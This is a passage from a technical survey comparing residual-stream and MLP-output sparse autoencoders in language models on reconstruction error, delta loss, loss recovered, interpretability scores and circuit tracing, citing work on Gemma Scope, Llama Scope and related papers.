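Residual-stream SAEs for middle layers are far from an FVU of 0.01. One residual-stream SAE for Mistral 7B has 131,000 latents and an L0 of 95 and still leaves 32% of the variance unexplained. More width might not solve this. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits the error of existing SAEs into a part that a linear map of the activation can predict and a remainder that it can't. In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, the remainder stayed roughly constant as SAEs of the same L0 got wider. If that continues, widening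 alone can't bring the error below that remainder.

A residual-stream SAE replaces the whole stream, while an MLP-output SAE replaces only one layer's update, so a fairer comparison would splice SAEs into every attention and MLP output up to the same point. Suppose the stream is the sum of 26 such outputs and an embedding, all uncorrelated and of equal variance, and each SAE has an FVU of 0.2. The errors then add up to 26/27 × 0.2, or about 19% of the stream's variance. This is almost the same as the 20% from one residual-stream SAE with the same FVU, but at an L0 of 50 per SAE it takes 1,300 active latents per token instead of 50. This estimate ignores how an error at one layer changes what later layers compute. The higher delta loss of residual-stream SAEs mostly reflects how much of the model each one replaces.

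### Whether every error does the same damage

The derivation assumes that errors of the same length are equally harmful in every direction. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee published an experiment that casts doubt on this. Using the GPT-2 small residual-stream SAEs from the previous section, he replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. He measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

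SAE errors looked oddly harmful compared with random perturbations, and some researchers suspected a fault in the training objective. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that much of the effect came from the choice of baseline. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little. Lee and Heimersheim instead perturbed activations along the difference between two random vectors, both drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

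On about two million tokens, they confirmed that reconstructions do more damage than uniformly random errors of the same length. Most of this gap disappeared when they used the new baseline. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL divergence as the baseline, but results varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues later summarised this work as showing that the effect disappears, which is a little stronger than the original result.

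*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, another 2024 paper, supports the milder reading. Its experiments moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's output changed most abruptly. That change came at around step 41 when the target was a real activation or an SAE's reconstruction of one, and at around step 52 when the target was random. Reconstructions mostly behaved like real activations, with a small systematic shift.

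None of these experiments included MLP outputs, so they don't show directly whether e_m and e_r differ in harm per unit of squared length, but they do give an idea of how much direction can matter. If MLP errors were of the harmful kind and residual-stream errors were as mild as uniformly random ones, Gurnee's largest ratio, 4.5, would shrink the twentyfold gap in the example to about 4.4, and the residual stream would still have the higher delta loss. His measurements also suggest that residual-stream errors are the more harmful ones, if MLP outputs behave like attention outputs. So direction can change the size of the gap but probably not which site has the higher delta loss, unless the MLP output is a large share of the stream.

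Engels and colleagues add some support for treating errors alike. They split the error into two parts with different properties. For example, an SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it worse than one trained on the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. But when they put each part into the forward pass separately, each raised the loss in proportion to its size.

The direction of the error does matter when the errors are closer in size. *ReSAE* (2026) trains each SAE on what is left of an activation after removing a linearly predictable part. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs, so their error was about a third larger. The model still predicted text better with them when several layers were replaced at once. An advantage of a few percentage points in FVU is therefore weak evidence about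 which SAE does less damage.

The quadratic approximation is also rough. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations further along a direction, the KL divergence stayed on a plateau at first, then rose roughly linearly. If an MLP-output error is short enough to stay on the plateau while a residual-stream error is not, the ratio of residual-stream loss to MLP-output loss is larger than the quadratic formula gives. If both errors are beyond the plateau, the ratio is smaller.

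### Loss recovered

Delta loss has no natural scale, and many papers convert it into a percentage. They run the model a third time with the activation replaced by zeros, record that loss as L_ablated, and compute

    loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

A perfect SAE gets 100% and an SAE that always outputs zeros gets 0% (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The measure is still in use. SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, scores both the loss and the KL divergence relative to zero ablation, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses both scores.

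This works well for comparing SAEs at one layer and site. L_clean and L_ablated are then the same for all of them, so the percentage is just a rescaled delta loss and always ranks them in the same order. Between sites, L_ablated changes, and the ranking can reverse. Here is the Mistral SAE, which is on the residual stream entering layer 16, next to an invented MLP-output SAE for the same model:

| | Clean | Spliced | Zero-ablated | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
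|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, residual stream | 1.51 | 1.63 | 10.37 | 0.12 | 98.7% |
| Hypothetical MLP output | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 80% |

The MLP-output SAE raises the loss by a sixth as much as the residual-stream SAE, but it recovers only 80% because deleting one MLP's output raises this imaginary model's loss by just 0.10. Deleting the whole stream raises the loss to 10.37, the result of guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary (ln 32,000 ≈ 10.37). The residual-stream SAE would have to raise the loss by about 1.8 to recover as little as 80%.

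The nearly perfect residual-stream percentage is also misleading by itself, because the SAE leaves 32% of the variance unexplained and lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 11%.

The invented numbers aren't far from real ones. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes tables for ordinary SAEs with 197,000 latents on the MLP outputs of Pythia-2.8B, an open model whose clean loss on the test text was 1.9698. Subtracting gives:

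| Layer | L0 | Delta loss | Loss added by zero ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.3 | 0.0098 | 0.0762 | 87.2% |
| 16 | 54.9 | 0.0094 | 0.0400 | 76.5% |
| 20 | 269.2 | 0.0088 | 0.1324 | 93.4% |

The three MLP-output SAEs increase the model's loss by about the same amount, but their percentages of loss recovered differ by up to 17 points, mainly because the model relies on some MLPs more than others. The layer 16 SAE has a lower delta loss than the layer 4 SAE but also recovers a lower percentage, so the two metrics rank them in opposite order even though both reconstruct MLP outputs.

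Replacing the activation with its mean instead of zeros makes the baseline fairer, because a constant mean carries no information about the text and later layers may depend on it. It would also match FVU, which uses the mean as its baseline. The sites would still differ, though. Lieberum and colleagues note that replacing the residual stream with its mean harms the model far more than doing the same to a single layer.

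If the quadratic approximation held all the way to mean ablation, loss recovered would equal 1 − FVU at every site and add no information. The Mistral SAE explains 68% of the variance but recovers a much larger share of the loss. Part of the difference arises because zero ablation also removes the mean, but even if the mean made up 60% of the squared length, the approximation would predict only about 87% loss recovered. The rest could come from the plateau, or from the SAE capturing the directions that matter most for prediction.

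Delta loss measures how much worse the model gets when it runs with the SAE in place, and can be compared between sites if the model and text are the same. It doesn't measure how well the SAE describes its site, since a useless SAE on an unimportant MLP can have a tiny delta loss. Loss recovered corrects for the importance of the site, but overcorrects for the residual stream, where the ablated baseline is so bad that almost any SAE scores above 95%. Comparisons between sites should report the clean, spliced and ablated losses so that readers can compute either measure.

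### When the loss falls

Both measures depend only on the probability of the correct token. If an SAE leaves that probability unchanged but changes the others, delta loss is zero and loss recovered is 100%, although the model now behaves differently. KL divergence detects such changes because it compares the whole distributions.

If the next tokens followed the original model's probabilities, the average delta loss would equal the KL divergence from the original model to the spliced one, so it could never be negative. In practice the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate, so splicing can improve its predictions by accident.

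When Lieberum and colleagues spliced SAEs for the base model into the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and tested it on users' prompts, the loss sometimes fell. They attribute this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to write good replies but not to predict what users will type. An SAE trained on the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B also lowered the loss on user prompts, from 3.25 to 3.17, which gave a loss recovered of 100.9%.

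*ScopeSAE* (2026) also reports SAEs with a negative delta loss, but with 64 active latents the spliced model's KL divergence from the original is 495, compared with 109 for a TopK SAE, and the normalised reconstruction error is 0.24, compared with 0.13. According to the paper, the SAE discards parts of the activation that don't help the prediction, which sharpens the prediction and moves it away from the original. This may improve prediction, but it is a concern for a researcher who wants to know what the original model computes, because the spliced model is no longer a close copy. When comparing sites, it would be safest to report KL divergence alongside delta loss.

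### The claim in Llama Scope

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) claim in *Llama Scope* that residual-stream SAEs generally do best, including on delta loss. They evaluated all 256 SAEs on 50 million tokens of held-out text. In the paper's text, they give figures for one residual-stream SAE, which has 128K latents at layer 15. It raises the base model's loss by 0.162 and the instruction-tuned model's loss by 0.090. They think the second increase is smaller because predicting the chat text is less sensitive to errors, not because the SAE suits the instruction-tuned model better.

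The uncentred formula for explained variance can't account for this result, which is also hard to square with the derivation above. An MLP-output SAE has the higher delta loss only if

    FVU_m > FVU_r / s

If the residual-stream SAE has an FVU of 0.2 and the MLP output has 5% of the residual stream's variance, the MLP-output SAE would need an FVU above 4 to add more squared error than the residual-stream SAE. An SAE that always output the mean would have an FVU of 1, so even replacing the MLP output with its mean would add less squared error than the residual-stream SAE does.

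The figure of 0.162 supports the same conclusion. In the Pythia table, zeroing an entire MLP output adds between 0.04 and 0.13 to the loss. For the claim to hold at layer 15, an MLP-output SAE for Llama would have to increase the loss by more than removing any of those three MLPs does. This comparison is only a rough guide because the models differ.

Cross-layer superposition, which He and colleagues conjecture is the cause, could raise the FVU of MLP-output SAEs. On its own, it would not raise the FVU above 1, because an SAE can always output the mean. Several other explanations remain possible.

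- **The word "generally".** It covers three measures, 32 layers and two widths, so residual-stream SAEs could lead overall without leading on delta loss at most layers.
- **The first few layers.** After the first block, the stream is a sum of three vectors. If the MLP output has a third of the variance, an FVU above 0.6 is enough for the MLP-output SAE to do worse. Errors at these layers also pass through the most later computation.
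- **Unusually long MLP outputs.** Llama 3.1 doesn't normalise its MLP outputs, so a few tokens may have very long ones. An SAE that gets these wrong could do a lot of damage on a small number of tokens, which would raise the average.
- **Markers at the start and end of a text.** The team left these tokens out of SAE training. If the evaluation spliced the SAEs in at those positions anyway, the SAEs would have had to reconstruct vectors unlike any in their training data, and the damage could differ a lot between sites.
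- **An error in the evaluation**, such as a wrong scaling constant for one site. Nothing in the paper points to one, but it could produce an FVU above 1.

A simple test would narrow these down. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, one could measure the increase in loss when the MLP output is replaced by its mean and compare it with the delta loss of the released MLP-output SAE. If the SAE raises the loss more than the mean does, something is wrong with the SAE or the evaluation at that layer. If it raises the loss less, one can check whether the residual-stream SAE at the same layer really has a lower delta loss. Until someone does this, the Gemma 2 curves are the better evidence on delta loss because they match the prediction from the arithmetic, though they come from one family of models with normalised MLP outputs.

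### How many latents the prediction depends on

Delta loss is a single number for a whole reconstruction, so it doesn't show which latents keep it low. The ratio r from the previous section, which Lieberum and colleagues call the uniformity of active latent importance, provides some of this information.

As L0 rises, the influence on the prediction spreads across latents most in the residual stream, which suggests caution with very sparse residual-stream SAEs. If twenty latents each have about the same effect on the prediction, dropping five of them loses about a quarter of the effect. If three latents have nearly all of the effect, an SAE can drop most of the others with little change to the prediction. Nobody has shown that r predicts how fast delta loss rises as L0 falls at each site, but one could test this with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which come at several L0 values per site.

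The measure has three limitations. Its gradient estimates the effect of a small change, whereas splicing replaces the whole activation at once. It uses the size of each effect and ignores its sign, so a latent that lowers the score of the correct token counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. It also covers only what the SAE reconstructed, so a missing feature could matter more for the prediction than any active latent without changing r.

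Olah and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a training objective that penalises latents according to their effect on the output. Lieberum and colleagues adapted this idea into r, which they used to measure SAEs they had trained in the ordinary way.

### Training on the model's predictions

If reconstruction error is a poor guide to delta loss, one can train an SAE directly on the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs in 2024, which minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the spliced model's. The SAE therefore has to keep the information that later layers use and may discard the rest. Because the spliced model may reach similar predictions through different computations, a second version also penalises errors in the activations of later layers.

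Karvonen argued in 2025 that a short period of end-to-end training at the end is enough. McDougall and colleagues adopted this for a selected few of the Gemma Scope 2 models, after ordinary training on reconstruction error. With MSE standing for that error, their objective is

    loss = (MSE + α · β · KL) / (1 + β),   where α = MSE / KL

(plus a tiny constant in the denominator of α to avoid dividing by zero). Training treats α as a fixed number when it computes gradients. The gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of

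    log MSE + β · log KL

so what counts is the percentage change in each term. With β = 1, an adjustment that lowers KL by 10% and raises MSE by 5% is worth making. This matters for comparing sites, because a splice at an MLP output usually causes a much smaller KL than a splice in the residual stream. Without α, the same β would put much more weight on predictions at one site than at the other.

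End-to-end training could reduce the residual stream's disadvantage, since a residual-stream SAE has more error to move into harmless directions. But the method also works at MLP outputs, and the Gemma Scope 2 report doesn't compare how much it reduces delta loss at each site.

A lower delta loss would also be weaker evidence of a good SAE after end-to-end training, because the SAE has trained on almost exactly that quantity. Lee and Heimersheim compared ordinary SAEs with two kinds of end-to-end SAE, a basic version and one with an extra penalty, on layer 6 of GPT-2 small at an L0 of about 30. They added the decoder directions of inactive latents to the residual stream and measured how much the predictions changed. The basic end-to-end latents had the smallest effect of the three, and those from the version with the extra penalty had less effect than ordinary latents at short distances.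 One would expect end-to-end latents to have the larger effect, since their training rewards affecting predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the space, so more of them point where the model is insensitive. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance for the same number of active latents.

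## Interpretability and the kinds of features found

An SAE can accurately reconstruct the activations at its site, and barely degrade the model's performance when spliced in, even if people can't interpret its latents. Researchers therefore score interpretability separately, usually on a sample of latents from each SAE.

### How a latent gets a score

In a human rating study, a rater reads texts that activate a latent, from strongly to weakly, and decides whether one pattern covers them all. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) asked five raters to answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. Rating by hand is slow, so these studies cover a few hundred latents out of millions.

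Simulation uses language models to explain a latent and score the explanation. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 for explaining neurons. One model reads texts that activate the latent and writes a short explanation. A model then reads only the explanation and the text, and predicts how active the latent is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. For example, if the true activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0 and the predicted ones are 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, the prediction misses one of the two active tokens and the correlation is 0.76.

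Simulation is expensive, and most of what it measures is whether the model can find the few tokens with nonzero activation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat an explanation as a classifier instead. They use two main tests:

- **Detection.** The scorer, a language model, reads whole passages and picks out those that should activate the latent.
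- **Fuzzing.** Each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the right tokens.

Detection and fuzzing tested each latent on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost roughly $600 to $700 by either test, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

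Fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One latent, with the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The explanation is specific enough for recognising the right token once it is marked, but much too vague for identifying which passages contain one.

The task is also easier than it would be on ordinary text because the test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in a thousand, and the scorer flags 80% of those passages and 10% of the others. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 85%, but on ordinary text fewer than one in a hundred of the passages it flags would activate the latent. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the explanation is roughly right, but it is little evidence that the explanation is complete.

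The explainer receives passages of only 32 tokens, so Paulo and colleagues expect it to do badly on latents that depend on longer contexts. This could affect the two sites differently. The residual stream probably has more of these latents, since its reconstruction error keeps rising further into a text than the MLP output's does.

The tests also cover only what activates a latent. In a residual-stream SAE at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, one latent makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and it scores 0.6 on detection. A latent can therefore score low even when it has a clear role in the output.

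### What the suites' own reports leave open

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al.) reprints the interpretability results from *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs. That study's design would suit a comparison of sites very well, because its 81 SAEs all have 131K latents and are roughly matched on sparsity. They cover the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each combination of site, layer and architecture (JumpReLU, TopK and the older Gated design), the study used the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150.

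Each of the five raters judged one latent from every SAE, which makes 405 ratings, or 135 per site. The team grouped the ratings by architecture, because they wanted to compare architectures, and found them about equal. Regrouping the ratings by site would be easy for anyone with the raw data, but it would only detect large differences. If about half the latents at each site got a "Yes", two sites would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

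The simulation scores in *Jumping Ahead* cover far more latents than the human study, with 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. *Jumping Ahead* plots these scores by site and layer, but comments only that layer 20 and the attention output seem to do worst. The plot also pools SAEs with very different L0 values, so it lacks the L0 matching that made the human study attractive.

Llama Scope scored 768 latents from residual-stream SAEs with 32K latents each. The SAEs were either TopK or ordinary ReLU, and 128 latents of each type came from each of layers 7, 15 and 23. GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly and rated the pattern from 1 (none) to 5 (clear, with no exceptions). The team also checked some latents by hand and found about 10% of them uninterpretable. Because the ratings used only the strongest activations, they don't cover what a latent does when it is weakly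 active. The later Gemma Scope 2 report also shows interpretability results for residual-stream SAEs.

So none of the three suites settles the comparison, and neither does early work. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 residual-stream latents for each method they tested and found that SAE latents were far easier to explain than the directions other methods produced. The SAEs' advantage shrank with depth and had almost vanished by the last layer of the small model they used. They also scored dictionaries trained on the MLP's neuron activations, but not on its output.

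### Scores split by site

Two studies report results by site. The first is the human study in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, in which raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters did not know which site each latent came from, with one exception for Gemma's attention SAEs. The team scored "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, and found no sign that the labels differed between the residual stream, MLP output and attention output (p = 0.92).

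That is weaker evidence of equality than it looks. With 114 latents per site, the analysis could easily miss a gap of 0.2 on the two-point scale. It paired latents by model, layer, site and rater, but not by L0. The SAEs also differed in width. Most of the Pythia residual-stream SAEs had 33K or 49K latents, and the MLP-output ones had 131K or 197K.

The same study contains a hint that the answer depends on the architecture. Gated SAEs scored 0.40 higher than ordinary ones on MLP outputs, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.63. On the residual stream they scored 0.07 lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Suppose the two sites really have the same average when one pools both architectures. Then half of each difference lies on either side of that average, and

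    ordinary SAEs:  residual − MLP = 0.035 + 0.20 = +0.235
    Gated SAEs:     residual − MLP = −0.035 − 0.20 = −0.235

Residual-stream SAEs would be more interpretable than MLP-output SAEs if both were ordinary SAEs, and less interpretable if both were Gated. This is a rough inference from noisy numbers. It matters because a Gated SAE with shared encoder weights computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE, the type used in Gemma Scope. The reputation of MLP-output SAEs for messy latents may come partly from the L1 penalty used in early versions.

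The second study, by Paulo and colleagues, compared SAEs on both sites of Llama 3.1 8B. The table below gives the median scores, with the range of the middle half of latents in brackets.

| What the scorer had to explain | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, 262K latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP output, 262K latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
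| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, 131K latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, 16K latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Random explanation | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

The residual stream scores 0.02 higher than MLP outputs on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection. The detection gap amounts to 8 more passages sorted correctly out of 200. It is small but not negligible, about what Gemma 2 9B gained from an eightfold increase in width. If each Llama row covers around 500 latents, the team's usual test size, the random error in the difference between medians would be about 0.01, and the detection gap would probably be real. However, the spread within each site is several times larger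 than the gap between them, and both sites score far higher than neurons.

It is unclear whether the two Llama SAEs had the same L0. Their width is uncertain too, because the results list 262K latents and an appendix on the SAEs lists 65K. The team also claims the same advantage for the residual stream in Gemma 2 9B, but the table of scores has no row for Gemma's MLP-output SAEs. The 16K Gemma SAEs that the team used had an average L0 across the 42 layers of about 47 on the MLP output and 39 on the residual stream. At the same width, then, the MLP-output SAEs had about 20% more active latents. The team released explanations for both sets, so someone could score them again at matched L0.

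### What each dictionary contains

Two dictionaries with equal scores can still describe different things. A residual-stream SAE's encoder is linear up to its threshold, so one can split the score of a latent into parts. With w as the encoder direction and b as the bias,

    w · r_after + b = w · r_before + w · a + w · m + b

The terms on the right are the contributions to the latent from earlier layers, this layer's attention, and this layer's MLP, in that order. For latent 3 in the first section's small example, the first two terms add up to 2.2 and the third is 1.0.

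Newness is a matter of degree in the residual stream, and whether that latent counts as inherited or new depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 2, it would have been active both before and after the MLP, so it would count as inherited. With a threshold of 3, the MLP's contribution turns it on, so it looks new at this layer, though over two thirds of its score was already in the stream.

An MLP-output latent may represent a feature that the layer introduces or one that it only strengthens. In the example, the MLP wrote along a direction that was already present in the residual stream. The latent's explanation (e.g. "French text") will often be the same in both cases, so one has to look at the stream before the MLP to tell them apart.

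This also affects how many distinct features a suite of SAEs contains. Gemma Scope's 16K residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have about 426,000 latents across the 26 layers. If most features stay in the stream for many layers after a layer writes them, many of those latents represent the same features. The MLP-output SAEs have the same number of latents but probably fewer repeats, since features already in the stream don't have to be written again. But one residual-stream SAE in a late layer can cover features from every earlier layer, while a search through the MLP outputs has to include every layer's SAE.

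### Following latents from layer to layer

Lieberum and colleagues listed matching latents across adjacent layers among the open problems that Gemma Scope might help with. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev et al., 2025) takes up this problem. It uses cosine similarity to compare the decoder direction of a latent in one layer's residual-stream SAE with the decoder directions in the previous layer's residual-stream SAE and in the same layer's MLP-output and attention-output SAEs. The method uses only the SAE weights, so it needs no text.

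The pattern of matches suggests where a latent came from. Leaving attention aside:

| Match in the earlier residual stream | Match in this layer's MLP output | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Inherited |
| Yes | Yes | Inherited, and this MLP can strengthen it |
| No | Yes | New at this layer |
| No | No | Built from several parts, or the two dictionaries divide the space differently |

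How many latents fall into each group depends on how similar two directions must be to count as a match. In a space with D dimensions, the best match for a given direction among F random directions has a cosine of about √(2 ln F / D). For 16K latents in Gemma 2 2B, whose stream has 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.09. Llama Scope reports that the closest pair among 32K random directions in 4,096 dimensions also had a cosine of 0.09, while every pair in a family of 36 latents about wars, pandemics and other disasters had a cosine of at least 0.28.

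Decoder directions cluster where the activations vary most, so a cosine of 0.3 is not the overwhelming evidence of a match that it would be if the directions were random. If they effectively filled only 200 dimensions, the best match by chance would have a cosine of about 0.31. A cosine of 0.9 is strong evidence of a match under either assumption, but one of 0.3 might be due to chance.

Matching decoder directions also can't show on which tokens this layer's MLP writes a direction, only that it can write it. The table's second row could describe a latent that the MLP strengthens, or one that earlier layers write on some tokens and this layer writes on others. If the MLP removes a feature, the decoder directions of its MLP-output and residual-stream latents have a cosine near −1, so a search for the highest cosine misses the match.

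Lawson and colleagues took a different approach to persistence in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). They trained a single SAE on the residual stream from every layer of a model, so that one latent could represent a feature as the stream carried it forward. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. For a given token, though, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. Latents were active at more layers in larger models, which is consistent with the stream changing less from one layer to the next in those models.

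This does not fit easily with the simple picture of inheritance. A feature's direction may drift from layer to layer until a latent stops matching it. Lawson and colleagues tested for this by mapping each layer's activations into a common basis with a learned transformation, and got much the same results. The SAE may also have separate latents for the same property at different depths because the rest of the stream has changed around it. Either way, information can persist in the stream even if the latent does not. Estimating inheritance by following latents may therefore give a lower figure than following decoder directions with a loose cutoff.

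### Half-built features

Cross-layer superposition would leave partial features in both kinds of dictionary, because an MLP output contains only one layer's contribution to a feature and the residual stream contains only the contributions written so far.

The problem should therefore shrink with depth in the residual stream, at least for features that the middle layers finish building, though new ones keep starting. It doesn't shrink at the MLP output, because later layers never add to that vector.

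Interpretability scores are a poor way to detect partly computed features. For example, if the finished feature is "the French government" and the early layers' contribution responds to the word "Paris", a latent for the partly computed version could score very well, because "the word Paris" is an easy explanation to test. The finished feature depends on more context and might score worse. A dictionary of partly computed features could then look more interpretable than a dictionary of the features the model goes on to use. This would be one reason to distrust a small difference in scores between the residual stream and the MLP output, and the effect could favour either site.

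### Random transformers and random seeds

The random baselines in the studies above are SAEs with untrained weights. In *Jumping Ahead*, an untrained SAE on the layer 20 residual stream had markedly worse simulation scores than trained ones, though still above zero. Paulo and colleagues' untrained SAE scored only slightly better than a random explanation. These baselines show that training the SAE matters, but not whether training the language model does.

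*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights to SAEs trained on the trained models. In many settings, the two had similar reconstruction metrics, and their latents got similar scores from an automated interpretability pipeline. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so its SAE latents can't represent concepts that the model computes.

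This is probably because text itself has plenty of structure. A random network still gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE can learn a latent for each common token or group of tokens. "The word 'because'" is a good explanation for such a latent and would pass both fuzzing and detection.

This weakens the case for the residual stream in particular. The token's embedding goes straight into the stream, so a residual-stream SAE can get simple token latents without any computation by the model's layers. The MLP output also depends on the token, but only through the layer's computation. Some of the stream's lead of 0.02 to 0.04 in Llama could come from such latents. One could test this by scoring SAEs for both sites in a trained model and in a random copy of it, then comparing the gain from training at each site. If the residual-stream SAE scored higher but gained less from training,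 it would be the worse guide to what the model has learned.

A second control is to retrain the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights, then looked for latents common to both. For SAEs with 131K latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. The pattern held across several layers, three language models and several SAE architectures. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

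That leaves about 92,000 latents in each SAE without a counterpart in the other. Many of these may still respond to something definite, since two SAEs can divide the same concept differently, for example by topic in one and by grammar in the other. Failing to find a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The 30% figure comes from an MLP, so it should not count against MLP-output SAEs without the same measurement on the residual stream of the same model, at the same width and L0. The residual-stream figure could be higher or lower. The stream accumulates many large, common features, which are probably easier to find twice. But it also has more features competing for the same number of active latents, which gives the SAE more ways to divide them up.

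### Sparse probing

The scores so far start from a latent and ask what it means. Sparse probing starts from a known property, such as whether a review is positive, and tests whether a few latents can detect it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run labelled texts through the model and the SAE.
2. Pick the k latents whose average activations differ most between the two classes, with k often as low as 1 or 5.
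3. Train a simple linear classifier on those latents and measure its accuracy on new texts.

High accuracy at k = 1 means the SAE has something close to a dedicated latent for the property. The test doesn't use written explanations, and it is useful for checking whether an SAE contains a feature one already has in mind.

SAEBench includes a sparse-probing test, but its main comparisons are between SAE architectures on the residual stream. No published benchmark appears to have compared the residual stream with the MLP output at equal width and L0. Comparing the two at a single layer would favour the residual stream. For example, if a model works out the language of a text in its first few layers, the stream at layer 20 would still carry the result, and an SAE there could have a latent for it, while the MLP at layer 20 may write nothing about language. It would be fairer to compare each site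 at its best layer, chosen on separate data so that the site with more varied dictionaries doesn't gain an advantage by chance.

For someone who has to pick one layer and one SAE, though, the residual stream is the better place to look for features, mostly because a single dictionary there can cover what many layers have written, and the widest released SAEs are at that site. The Llama scores also favor the residual stream, but they are weak evidence because they are close and there is uncertainty about sparsity. Human raters saw no difference. The MLP-output SAE is more relevant for studying which features a particular layer adds, and the scores give no sign that its latents are much harder to understand.

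## Tracing circuits with each kind of autoencoder

Interpretability scores rate latents one at a time, but explaining how a model reaches an answer also requires knowing which latents affect which others. A feature circuit is a graph whose nodes are latents and whose edges are estimates of how much one latent affects another. A useful circuit leaves out everything that doesn't matter for the behaviour being explained.

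*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most of the work below builds on and applied it to Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. The 2025 conference version adds Gemma 2 2B.

### Building the graph

Their main test is subject–verb agreement. A model should prefer "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The metric m = log P(are) − log P(is) measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The method has five steps.

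1. Take an SAE for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. The team trained its own for Pythia-70M. For Gemma 2 2B it used the 16K SAEs from Gemma Scope, picking the one with L0 closest to 100 at each site.
2. Rewrite every activation as x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε, where fᵢ is the activation of latent i, vᵢ is its decoder direction, b is a bias and ε is the error term, the part of x that the SAE misses. The right-hand side equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same, but one can now intervene on each fᵢ and each ε separately.
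3. Estimate the effect of each of these nodes on m.
4. Drop the nodes whose average effect is smaller than a threshold.
5. Estimate the edges between the remaining nodes and drop the weak ones.

The exact effect in step 3 comes from running the model on one sentence (the clean one), setting a single node a to the value it has on the other sentence, and recording the change in m:

    IE(a) = m(clean, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean)

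Gemma 2 2B has about 1.3 million latents across its 78 SAEs, at every token position, and the exact calculation needs a separate run for each. A gradient gives an approximation:

    IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every node. If a latent's activation goes from 0 to 3 and the gradient is 0.2, its estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

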